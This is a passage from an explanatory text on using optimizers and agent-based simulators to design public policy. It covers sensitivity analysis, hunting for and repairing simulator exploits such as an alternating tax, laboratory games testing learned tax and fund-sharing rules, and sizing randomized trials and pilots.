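The researchers also tested how the finished rules perform if the fitted responses are wrong. They multiplied the effect of restrictions on transmission by between 0.85 and 1.15, and their effect on unemployment by between 0.5 and 1.5. They then ran the real policies and the learned rules at every point on a grid of these multipliers, without further training.

The learned rules kept their advantage at most points and lost it only when both responses changed strongly. This test is better than many because it changes two assumptions together and compares the rules at each point, instead of reporting only one rule's score.

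The comparison probably favors the learned rules unfairly. The real policies are replayed as recorded, so they stay the same even when the simulated epidemic gets much worse, while the learned rules adjust to current infections. Real governors would have adjusted too, so a fairer comparison would use a simple model of how they responded to infections and deaths.

The range for transmission is also narrow for a simulator that explains only about a third of the variation in deaths. Every point on the grid keeps the straight-line effect, the inferred welfare weights and the rule that payments can't help the federal economy, so the grid can't show how much these assumptions contribute to the gain.

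An analyst can also average the gain over plausible parameter values instead of reporting it only at the best guess. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) found that averaging roughly halved the largest marginal benefit of measures that reduce contact between people. The paper recommends caution in counting on indirect effects, such as infections that vaccination prevents in other people, when parameters are very uncertain.

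### Dividing the gain among assumptions

The simplest way to compare assumptions is to change one at a time, but the results can mislead when assumptions reinforce each other. In this invented example, a new tax does well in a simulator built on two assumptions: workers cannot hide income (A), and they cannot move it between years (B). The analyst builds a realistic alternative to each, keeps the tax fixed, lets the agents relearn and measures the gain over the status quo.

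| Assumptions in the simulator | Gain, % of welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both (the planner's simulator) | 10 |

Removing only assumption A from the planner's simulator reduces the 10-point gain by 9 points, and removing only B reduces it by 6, so the two losses add up to more than the whole gain. If the simulator starts without either assumption, adding only A gains 4 points and adding only B gains 1, which leaves half of the gain unexplained. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) partly addresses this dependence on the starting point by repeating its one-at-a-time tests with the other settings fixed at several different values.

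*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, split the gain among the assumptions by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the analyst could add them. A adds 4 if it comes first and 10 − 1 = 9 if it comes second, so its share is 6.5. B adds 1 if it comes first and 10 − 4 = 6 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. The shares add up to the full gain of 10. Owen and Prieur explain in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) that this is the only method with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two scores are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares for the separate scores.

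In this case the analyst should look for evidence about hidden income first, because the tax still gains 4 per cent if only A is right, but 1 per cent if only B is right. The share of the gain attributed to each assumption depends on the alternatives it is tested against, so the analyst should write those down before seeing the results. An outside review commissioned by Salesforce warned that officials might adjust a simulator's parameters until it gave the result they wanted, and they could choose a sensitivity test's alternatives the same way.

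*Sobol indices* measure how much each assumption contributes to the variation in the gain. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible settings and calculates two figures for each assumption:

first-order index of A = Var(E[gain | A]) / Var(gain)

total index of A = 1 − Var(E[gain | everything except A]) / Var(gain)

The first-order index measures A's effect by itself, and the total index adds every interaction that involves A. If A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be right or wrong, the variance of the gain is about 15.2. The first-order indices are 70 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, and the total indices are 80 and 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of the variance comes from the interaction between A and B, which counts towards both totals.

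Owen and Prieur also apply Shapley values to variance. With independent inputs, an input's share lies between its two Sobol indices. Here the shares are about 75 and 25 per cent. They differ from the 65 and 35 per cent above because they divide the variance of the gain rather than the gain itself.

These methods take a lot of computing. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* reports that Sobol indices require N(d + 2) runs for d parameters, where N is in the hundreds or thousands. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. If the agents had to relearn in each run, and this took 13 minutes as in Ponse and colleagues' fast tax simulator, doing the runs one after another would take about 108 days. Exact Shapley values for ten on-or-off assumptions require running all 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to group related assumptions or drop unimportant ones first.

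Gains are also harder to attribute when parameters are correlated, as infectiousness and caution are in the earlier example of falling infections. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that Sobol indices then no longer represent shares of the variance, and that Shapley values can't separate interaction from correlation. In an example from Owen and Prieur, two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and only one affects the result, but Shapley values still give the other 32 per cent of the credit. This problem doesn't affect the 6.5 and 3.5 in the tax example, because the analyst sets each assumption directly.

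Some settings matter only when another assumption is present. For example, the size of a fine for tax evasion has no effect if the simulated people cannot evade tax. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) notes that standard methods assume every combination of inputs is possible, which makes them unsuitable for models with optional rules of this kind. An analyst can treat evasion and its fine as one assumption and switch them on or off together.

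Assumptions about a model's form can matter as much as the numbers put into it. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) swapped whole assumptions in a COVID-19 simulation. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that fades over 180 days raised the peak of infections by 22.3 per cent and added 15,240 deaths. Making severe cases more common raised the peak by only 8.1 per cent but added 31,100 deaths. Which assumption matters most depends on the outcome being measured, so an analyst judging a rule should measure how each assumption changes the rule's gain, not just deaths or infections.

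### Behaviour that no parameter represents

These methods can test only the assumptions that someone thinks to change. The alternating-tax simulator has no setting for how much pay workers postpone, so an analyst could vary wages, tax rates and collection costs, and the new tax would still score better as long as collection costs were above zero.

The pandemic simulator has a similar gap. Transmission depends on the restrictions in force, so simulated people never stay at home just because they are afraid, as real people did. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* used phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses to compare places in the same local area under different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

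Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin (2026), in *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic, the Netherlands*, found that people in the Netherlands consistently protected themselves more as hospital admissions rose. Accounting for this shrank almost all the estimated effects of government measures on the behaviours in their surveys. The estimates for advice to get tested fell by 33 to 100 per cent. The study is observational, and it also found that closing leisure venues greatly reduced visits to them.

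Leaving out voluntary caution could bias the pandemic study's result in either direction. Governments tightened restrictions when people were already frightened and avoiding some infections by choice. A model without fear may therefore overestimate how many infections the restrictions prevented, which would make a strict start look too effective. It may also overestimate how many jobs the restrictions eliminated, because some were lost when customers chose to stay away. That would make a strict start look too harmful. The grid varies the strength of both responses, but none of its settings make people more careful as deaths rise.

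Pangallo and colleagues included this behaviour and varied its strength. With fear at its fitted level, closing all non-essential businesses instead of none raised unemployment by 64 per cent and cut deaths by 35 per cent. With those businesses closed, making fear ten times as strong raised unemployment by 40 per cent and cut deaths by 50 per cent. In their simulator, a behaviour that another simulator leaves out had effects about as large as those of closing the businesses.

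Once modelers add such a response with an adjustable strength, an analyst can include it in a grid or a Shapley calculation. Setting the strength to zero reproduces the original simulator. Estimating the real strength is harder. Pangallo and colleagues warn that their fitted value mixes the effects of fear and government measures, because they had no data from an outbreak without restrictions.

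## Using the optimizer to find faults in the agent model

Running the planner can expose responses missing from the agent model that sensitivity tests can't find. Anyone who reads the alternating tax is likely to ask why the workers don't postpone their pay, which is much less likely to occur to someone reading the simulator's code. A designer can therefore run the planner without intending to adopt its proposals, study how the highest-scoring rules work, repair the agent model and search again.

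### Trying to break a model

*Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (Miller, 1998) proposed using a search algorithm to "break" a simulation. The analyst starts with a calibrated model and one of its results. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates so far, then searches for parameter values that change the result as much as possible. *Beyond Corroboration* (Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon, 2015) explains that the parameters stay close to their calibrated values. If the result still changes a great deal, it depends on details that the data may not settle.

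Miller tested the method on World3, which simulates the world's population, economy and resources from 1900 to 2100 and was the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Such a model is hard to check by reading it, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, because a reader can often work out how a small part behaves (the stock of ores and fossil fuels, for instance, can never rise) but not how all the parts interact. Miller's search found small nonlinear effects that strongly influence the results, and Miller regards them as possible weak points in the model. Changing one parameter at a time can easily miss such effects because, with three settings for each of ten parameters, it tests only 21 of the 59,049 combinations.

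A designer can use the same method to test a finished tax by holding it fixed and letting the algorithm vary every parameter within its plausible range to make the gain over the status quo as small as possible. This goes further than the pandemic study's grid, which varied only two responses, but it still changes only parameters already in the model. To find behaviour the model leaves out, the designer holds the parameters fixed and lets the planner vary the tax rule.

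### Repairing a model with judgements

*RENEW*, published in July 2026, tests a way to repair an exploited model without collecting the extra real-world data that Ibarz and colleagues recommend. Judges compare two simulated events and pick the more realistic one.

The wording of the question affects which behavior a judge's answers reinforce. Suppose one simulated runner gets through a maze in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7 steps along the corridors. A judge asked which runner did better may choose the first, and training on that answer would reinforce the error. Asking which run is more realistic avoids this, because the judge will choose the second. For a tax, the equivalent question is whether workers would really behave this way, rather than whether the tax is good.

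The method uses three copies of the model and starts most of its simulated steps in situations where the copies disagree. For each situation, it generates two possible next states and asks for a judgement. If the model gives them probabilities p and q, the method takes the chance that a judge prefers the first to be

p / (p + q)

Training then adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices more likely. If the model gives a step through a wall a probability of 0.8 and a step along the corridor 0.2, the formula predicts that judges will prefer the wall 80 per cent of the time, and training lowers that figure each time a judge prefers the corridor. After each round, the program measures the disagreement again and moves on to whatever remains uncertain.

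The researchers trained maze models on 500 recorded steps per copy and then repaired them with 1,600 judgements. The table shows the percentage of steps the models predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Situations chosen at random | Situations chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

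The confidence intervals for the two repair methods, choosing situations at random and choosing them by disagreement, overlap in the larger mazes. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 judgements about random situations raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while choosing situations by disagreement lowered it to 0.026. A repair can therefore damage parts of a model that were right. On two tasks with continuous motion, random choice did better at the settings that gave the lowest errors.

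Each judgement contains little information, so a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps. The judge was a program that knew the correct next state, so the experiments didn't show how well human judges would do. The researchers measured prediction errors but didn't test whether a program trained in the repaired model performed better in the real maze. Better predictions don't guarantee a better ranking of rules, as the example of two simulators at an effective horizon of 10 showed.

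The most serious limitation for a tax simulator is that the model generates both options. If simulated workers can't postpone their pay, neither option will include that behavior, and no judge can choose it. Refitted copies of the model would share this gap, so nothing in the method would prompt a question about it. Judges of a tax therefore need to see the planner's own exploits and have space to write what people would do instead.

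### The loop

1. Maximize the simulated gain over the status quo, without the penalties and limits that a designer would use when looking for a rule to adopt. Run a second search for rules that score implausibly badly, since the simulator may underrate good rules and an ordinary planner would never propose them.
2. Before searching, write down what would be implausible, such as revenue that exceeds the tax workers paid or a gain larger than any past reform achieved. Inspect the smaller gains as well. The alternating tax raised the score by only 1.7 per cent.
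3. Keep exploits that work in different ways, using the archive described below.
4. Simplify each exploit by removing one feature at a time until the gain disappears. Then follow the money through the accounts of a few simulated people.
5. Log the rule, the simulator version, the random seeds, the score, the suspected cause, the evidence for it and the repair.
6. Sort the finding, repair the simulator if necessary and refit it to the data. Rerun every earlier exploit and every historical check, then search again.

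An ordinary planner is poor at the third step because it concentrates on whatever scores highest. If one bug adds 20 per cent to welfare, almost every proposal will use that bug. Chérel and colleagues make a similar criticism of Miller's search, which narrows towards a single way of breaking the model. Their alternative divides the possible results into cells, based on two or three measurements, and counts how often the search has landed in each. The algorithm produces new candidates by combining and altering candidates from rarely visited cells, and it keeps one candidate per cell.

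In a test on a simulation of flocking birds, this method found all five known types of group motion, along with many patterns that three standard sampling methods missed. For a tax, the measurements should reflect how a gain arises, such as how much the rates vary between years and between people. The designer can keep the highest-scoring tax in each cell, so a bug that produces very high scores fills a few cells instead of the whole list.

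### Sorting what the search finds

Robert Axelrod, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, warned that it is hard to know whether an unexpected result comes from a programming mistake or follows from the model itself. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) quote this warning in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* and divide modelling into four stages. Someone describes the real system in words, a modeller turns the description into an exact specification, a computer scientist finds an approximation that a computer can run, and a programmer writes the code. Each stage can introduce a fault, so it makes sense to check them in reverse order, starting with the code.

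| Question about the exploit | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what the specification says? | Coding bug: correct the code and add an automatic test |
| Does the gain survive changes to arbitrary settings, such as the time step? | Artifact: change the setting or model that feature properly |
| Can the simulated people do everything real people would do under this rule? | Missing behaviour: add the response and estimate its strength |

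An exploit that passes all three checks may be a real discovery. The analyst can do the first check by calculating a few agents' results by hand from the specification. The third check is much harder because it requires knowledge of real people. Payroll clerks and tax advisers are likely to spot a response missing from the model before programmers do.

Chérel and colleagues sorted results in a similar way for MARIUS, a model of 1,145 Soviet cities over 30 years from 1959. They let its parameters vary over very wide ranges and found 4,555 distinct patterns of growth and inequality. In some runs, most cities lost at least nine-tenths of their people within 11 years, which the researchers took as evidence against the model's assumptions. They traced one case of extreme growth to an unreasonably high value of a single parameter, whose allowed range was therefore too wide. In another pattern,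 a couple of large cities grew while smaller ones shrank, and the researchers considered this a possible forecast.

### Repairing the alternating-tax simulator

Suppose the planner in the alternating-tax example can set a different rate of up to 60 per cent for each year and each group of workers, as long as the average is 30 per cent. The first search finds the alternating tax. The code matches its specification, so this is not a bug. The gain comes from skipping one year's collection, and it depends on workers leaving all their pay in the taxed year. The designer therefore lets workers postpone up to half of a year's pay when the next year's rate is lower.

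The second search finds a 60 per cent tax on workers born in even years and no tax on anyone else. Each worker's rate is the same every year, so nobody has a reason to postpone their pay, and the state collects from only half the workers. Real people would have their pay sent to a spouse or business partner born in an odd year. The designer then makes a more general repair, which lets workers move up to half their pay to any year or person with a lower rate.

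| Search | Highest-scoring tax found | Score when found | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% and 60% in alternate years | 29,500 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 60% or 0%, depending on year of birth | 29,500 | 14,500 |
| 3 | 30% for everyone, every year | 29,000 | – |
| 4 (planner can also choose when to collect) | 30% for everyone, collected every second year | 29,500 | – |

The birth-year tax would also have scored 29,500 in the first search. An archive with separate cells for variation between years and between people could have revealed both exploits at once.

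The fourth search may have found a real saving. Everyone pays the same rate on all income, so workers gain nothing by moving pay, and the state still saves 500 per worker. But the simulated workers always pay their bills, while some real workers would spend the money before a two-year bill arrived. The saving disappears if more than about 1.7 per cent of the tax goes unpaid. The designer should not classify the result as a real saving or a model fault until there is evidence, perhaps from self-employed people who already pay in arrears.

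The figure of half is a guess that the original data can't confirm, so setting the strength of each repair also requires outside evidence, such as the British dividend records.

### Narrow repairs and one-sided repairs

The first repair removed the alternating tax but left the broader fault in place: simulated workers still couldn't move income to wherever the tax was lower. The designer can test whether a repair is general by withholding some of the exploits from the person making it. If the repair removes only the exploits that person saw, it is too narrow.

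Repairing the agent model only when a tax rule scores implausibly well biases the model against new taxes. Each repair gives simulated people another way to defeat a new tax, and nobody looks for missing responses that would make one work better. After enough rounds, the simulator may score the status quo above anything the planner proposes. Also searching for rules that score implausibly badly helps to correct this.

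### When judges are wrong

*RENEW* targets only obvious errors and relies on people's strong sense of how objects move, which begins in infancy. Nobody has a comparable sense of how a country would respond to an unfamiliar tax. Chérel and colleagues note that almost every system of cities with census records has been growing, but Russia's began to shrink after the Soviet Union fell, while its population kept concentrating in the larger cities. If a simulation had produced that pattern in 1985, a panel of experts might well have called it a fault.

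When a judge finds a simulated worker's behaviour unrealistic, the analyst should investigate before changing the agent model. The judge should first name the missing response and give a real case of it. It also helps to show judges one worker's circumstances and actions without revealing the rule's score or who proposed the rule. The analyst can mix in real records from unusual past reforms. If judges call 30 per cent of the real records unrealistic, their objections to simulated ones deserve less weight.

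### When to stop searching

A search that stops finding new exploits may still have missed some. Chérel and colleagues ran the MARIUS model about 36 million times, and new patterns stopped appearing after about 13.5 million runs. They caution that when discoveries slow down, the model may have no more patterns, or the rest may be very hard to reach. In the flocking test, the simpler sampling methods found a few patterns that the better method missed, so a designer should use more than one kind of search.

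Planted faults provide a more direct measure. A colleague makes copies of the simulator and removes one known response from each, such as the ability to postpone pay, without telling the people running the search. Suppose the search exposes 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80 per cent, and has also found 8 real ones. If real faults are equally easy to find, there were about 10 in total and about 2 remain. The true number is probably higher, because faults that the designers overlooked are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Even if the search exposes all 20 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be as low as 86 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

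The designer can reasonably stop looking for faults when several kinds of search, each testing far more rules than the final design search will, find nearly all the planted faults and no new real ones. The latest repairs should also have left the ranking of the leading rules unchanged, and outside evidence should support how each of those rules achieves its gain. If every round still reveals another missing behaviour, the designer should stop repairing the model and restrict the planner to rules closer to the current one.

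## Testing the rule on real people

Simulators built by different teams can contain the same mistake about how people behave, so a rule that has passed every check on a computer still needs a test on people. The cheapest test reuses records of past decisions that officials made at random. A laboratory game costs more, and a pilot or randomized trial costs the most and can take years. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, because a rule that fails one doesn't need the more expensive ones.

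### Reusing randomized records

Suppose a tax office once held a lottery to decide which firms would get a reminder letter, and a planner now proposes sending letters only to small firms. By chance, some firms in the records got exactly what the new rule would have given them, and their payments are direct evidence about the rule. *Inverse probability weighting* averages the outcomes of these firms and gives more weight to those whose treatment was less likely:

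V = Σ(M·Y/π) / Σ(M/π)

Y is a firm's payment, and M is 1 if the firm got the treatment the new rule would have given it and 0 otherwise. π is the probability that the lottery gave the firm the treatment it got.

Bansak and colleagues list three conditions for using this estimator. Among firms with the same recorded facts, the treatment a firm received must be unrelated to how much it was likely to pay. Every treatment the new rule assigns must have had some chance of occurring, and one firm's treatment must not affect another firm's payment. Bastani and colleagues add that the planner must not have used the same records to choose the rule.

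The *doubly robust* estimator also uses a model's predictions. If m is the predicted payment under the new rule and N is the number of firms, it is

V = (1/N) × Σ[m + M·(Y − m)/π]

Suppose one small firm would pay 100 if it got a letter, the model predicts 160, and the lottery gave letters to half of all firms. If the firm got a letter, its term in the sum is 160 + (100 − 160)/0.5 = 40. If it didn't, its term is 160. Each happens half the time, so the average is 100, the amount the firm would really pay. A better model that predicts 110 would give terms of 90 or 110, which also average 100.

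The bad prediction therefore adds variance but no bias. The standard deviation of a firm's term is the size of the model's error times √((1 − π)/π). It is 60 for the bad model and 10 for the better one. An analyst can even use the planner's faulty simulator as the model if the lottery's probabilities are right. The estimator also works in large samples if the probabilities are wrong but the model is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. It may not work if both are wrong.

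Rare treatments make both estimators imprecise. If the lottery had given letters to only 2 per cent of firms, the standard deviation for the bad model would be 420 instead of 60. Having many options also makes the estimators imprecise. If officials had spread refugees evenly at random over 43 towns, only about 23 in every 1,000 would have gone to the town an algorithm chose for them. In Bansak and colleagues' placement data, adding a prediction model cut the variance by about 5 per cent in one analysis and 42 per cent in another. Even the more precise of these estimates had a confidence interval from 0 to 17 percentage points.

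These methods suit decisions that officials make case by case, such as audits, letters and placements. They can't evaluate a new national tax schedule, because nobody in the records had any chance of facing it. They can also miss gaming, because firms in the lottery didn't know whether they would get a letter. Once the new rule is public, large firms will know they won't get one.

### Laboratory games with the AI Economist's tax

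In a laboratory game, participants play for real money under the new rule and alternative rules. Zheng and colleagues tested a tax from the 2020 version of the AI Economist this way, with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four gathered wood and stone and built houses in five-minute games on the same map as the simulated agents. They played under no tax, the US federal tax, the Saez tax and a fixed schedule taken from the AI Economist, in random order. Each participant earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

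The researchers had to change the game for people. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. People also earned much less than the agents, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, without retraining the tax.

In the first batch of 51 games, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. In the second batch of 60 games, it beat all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer participants. In the simulator, the AI Economist had beaten the Saez tax by 16 per cent on equality times productivity. That lead did not carry over to people, although the simulated planner could change its rates every year, while the schedule tested on people was fixed.

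These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The researchers excluded 14 games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins, because of connection problems and inactive players. A tax that discourages work can also reduce earnings, so this exclusion could have removed that tax's worst games. Excluding games based only on connection records would have been safer. The game also left out trade, the researchers' main explanation for why the Saez formula did worse than the learned tax in the simulator.

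People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. The researchers attribute this behavior partly to the lack of trading.

### Rules trained on imitations of people

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner on simulated players that imitated real ones. In each of the game's ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each. All four decide how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it among them. The researchers recorded people playing this game and trained neural networks to copy how they played and voted. The planner then searched for the rule that would win the most votes.

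New participants played one game under the learned rule and another under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |
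| Rule learned from "rational" simulated players | 57.2% |

The comparison most relevant to exploitation came last, with a second planner trained in the same way, except that its simulated players rationally maximized their own winnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer ones. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. When all four started with the same amount, the two learned rules were about equally popular. The result is a value inversion if the rational players preferred the second rule, as one would expect, since it was optimized for them.

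Koster, Pîslar and colleagues later used a game in which bad decisions can destroy the economy (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, 2025). A planner hands out money from a shared pool to four players. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, and they keep the rest. If the pool runs out, the game ends. The planner's goal was to maximize the total players kept over 40 rounds.

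The first experiment tested the learned rule and three simpler ones on 640 new participants, with 40 groups per rule. Players kept about 150 per cent more in total under the learned rule than under the best alternative, which gave each player money in proportion to what they had last returned. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 0.4 (0 means that everyone has the same amount). The results closely matched earlier predictions from simulated players, including how long the pool lasted and how many players stayed active.

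The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the learned one. It mixes equal shares with proportional ones, and the weight on equal shares is

w = (R/200)^22

where R is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. When the pool is 95 per cent full, w is about 0.32, and at 75 per cent it is only 0.002. The simulated players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one, and it did, although they had never been trained on it. A retrained planner later produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but more inequality. Participants preferred the simple rule and found it easier to understand. That preference may partly reflect the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the goal of the learned one.

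In the last experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned rule and fell under the proportional one, so a single game would have understated the difference between them.

### Why these rules transferred and a tax might not

The simulated players in the 2025 study were accurate partly because the researchers had first recorded people under many randomly varied rules. A finance ministry usually has records of only a few tax schedules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a paradox in which the planner needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but the data for that model must come from people living under the rule. One answer is to alternate between collecting data and improving the rule. In a project the paper reviews, researchers started with a random rule, recorded people playing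 under it, trained simulated players on the recordings, used those players to improve the rule, and then repeated the process. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate people miss sudden changes in what a whole group does. For example, few people buy a telephone when hardly anyone else has one, but demand jumps once enough people own one. They also point out that participants who know their behaviour will shape the next rule may act strategically to influence it.

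A game also tests only the actions its designers include. If participants can't postpone their pay, the alternating tax will look just as good with people as it did in the simulator. The designers should therefore give participants more options than the simulated agents had, and perhaps a prize for finding a way to avoid the tax. Even then, a half-hour game can't reproduce what tax advisers will discover over several years.

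### Pilots and randomized trials

Refugee placement provides the most direct evidence on an optimized public policy. The Swiss trial described earlier, whose results came out in 2026, found a much smaller gain than the historical data had suggested. Switzerland already assigned asylum seekers to its cantons at random, which gave the trial a natural comparison group (Immigration Policy Lab, 2018). According to Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023), testing began in 2020, and placement officers decided what to do with each recommendation.

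Other governments and agencies have started using the algorithm without waiting for those results. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* reports that a US resettlement agency has used it for placement recommendations since 2023. The Dutch government uses a version to help match refugees with work. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines its unintended effects on refugees' rights and social inclusion, which a trial measuring only employment would miss.

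A trial may also test more than the algorithm. The Airbel Impact Lab, part of the International Rescue Committee, ran a randomized trial of a programme that combines an algorithm for matching job seekers with jobs, employment officers, financial support and behavioural nudges. Measuring what the algorithm adds requires a control group that gets the same services with ordinary matching, rather than one that gets no help.

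### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Let d be that effect in standard deviations of the outcome. With two equal groups, a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size), each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 174 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,568. If the simulator predicts 0.3 and the real effect is 0.1, a trial sized for the prediction has about a 15 per cent chance of detecting it. Even if the trial detects the effect, it will overstate it, because with 174 people per group an estimate must be at least 0.21, about twice the real effect, to be statistically significant. The designer should therefore base the size of the trial on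 the corrected gain rather than the score from the search.

In the Swiss case, a trial with about 207 people per group would have been large enough to detect the rise in employment originally projected, from 15 to 26 per cent, but would very probably have missed a true gain of 2.2 percentage points, which is what the real trial estimated. Even the real trial, with roughly 1,000 people per group, had only about an even chance of detecting a gain that small, judging by the width of its confidence interval. It would have needed nearly twice as many people for 80 per cent power.

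If officials follow only half of the algorithm's recommendations and the ignored ones have no effect, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. The analyst should still compare everyone in the two groups as originally assigned, because officials may follow the algorithm mainly in easy cases.

Testing several optimized rules in one trial brings back the optimizer's curse. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the rule with the highest uncorrected average was the best way to decide which rule to adopt, but estimating how much it would achieve often required a correction. A government that can afford it could instead run a second trial with only the winner and the status quo rule.

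### What a pilot misses

A small pilot can miss effects that appear only when everyone is under the new rule. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and an algorithm helps 20 job seekers in a trial apply for them first. The 20 do better than the control group, but if they only take jobs that others would have got, giving the algorithm to everyone will not raise employment. The trial may even count the gain twice, because the people who miss out on those jobs can be in the control group.

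Researchers can look for this displacement directly. *Refugee Labor Market Integration at Scale* studies a large German programme to help people find work, which did not use an optimized rule. The rate at which unemployed Ukrainian refugees found jobs nearly doubled, and the study detected no harm to unemployed Germans or other immigrants.

Randomizing whole areas helps because people who compete for the same jobs then live under the same rule. The designer can also vary the share of people treated, for example by giving the algorithm to 20 per cent of job seekers in some areas and 80 per cent in others. Comparing the untreated people across these areas shows whether they lose out as the programme grows.

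Assigning whole areas to each rule requires a larger trial than assigning individuals, because people in the same area tend to have similar outcomes. If each area has k participants and the correlation between two people in the same area is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as many people. With 100 people per area and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 4,700 people in 47 areas under each rule. With 1,000 people per area, it would still require about 33 areas. Adding areas is therefore much more useful than adding people to the same areas.

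Even testing a rule on whole areas can mislead if people or firms can move between them. A district with a lower business tax may attract firms from its neighbours, which looks like growth in a pilot. If the whole country adopts the tax, districts can no longer attract firms from each other this way. Using larger areas with buffer zones between them reduces this problem, but it can't show how a rule would affect national prices or trade.

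People also need time to adapt. Behavior changed between the first and third common-pool games in less than an hour, but taxpayers may take years to find a loophole. A pilot should therefore report its results year by year. If the gain shrinks each year, the average over the whole pilot overstates what the rule will achieve later.

Finally, people respond differently to a rule they expect to end. A two-year tax cut gives them a reason to move income into those two years, as Lucas's example of the temporary tax credit showed for investment, so the pilot will overstate the lasting response. A pilot of a two-year training subsidy may understate it, because few people will choose a four-year course in response. The designer can measure how much the end date matters by promising the rule to some participants for two years and to others for ten, then comparing how the two groups behave in the first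 year.

### Experimenting with a faulty simulator

A government that has a simulator and can run trials must decide when a trial is worth running. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for an operator of many similar units, such as shops. The operator starts with the rule that performs best in a simulator fitted to past data, but conditions may have changed since. If a shop sells out every day, its records don't show whether a larger order would also have sold, and refitting the simulator to those records wouldn't reveal this either.

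The researchers compare four strategies: keep the rule, refit the simulator to whatever data the rule produces, explore by trying other actions anywhere at any time, or run experiments on a sample of units for a fixed period. The strategies differ in how much loss, as calculated in the simulator, they allow from actions the simulator doesn't recommend. The first two allow none, experiments allow a limited amount, and exploration allows any amount.

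If nothing has changed, no strategy can beat the original rule. If an untried action is steadily improving, however, the loss from never trying it can grow with the square of time. In their example, the untried action gains D in each period and overtakes the current one after T₀ periods. Over N periods, the loss compared with the best fixed plan is at least

D × ((N − T₀)/2)² − D/4

With D = 1 and T₀ = 20, this is about 1,600 over 100 periods and 8,100 over 200. Refitting doesn't reduce the loss, because the current action's results stay the same throughout.

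An experiment is worth running only when existing data leave the best action uncertain or when refitting lags behind a continuing change. Otherwise it only costs money. A small budget limits an experiment's ability to detect a hidden change. The chance of detecting one can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most the total budget divided by the smallest loss from trying a worse action once.

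The researchers tested the strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original rule by more than about 3 per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had risen at many machines without showing up in the sales data, experiments raised value by a median of 72 per cent. The median gain was 51 per cent for refitting, and 50 and 35 per cent for two exploration methods. When nothing had changed, experiments did about 2 per cent worse than refitting, close to the cost the simulator had predicted. The exploration methods did 16 to 96 per cent worse than the original rule. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and for estimating the cost, but the experiments it selected did no better than randomly chosen ones.

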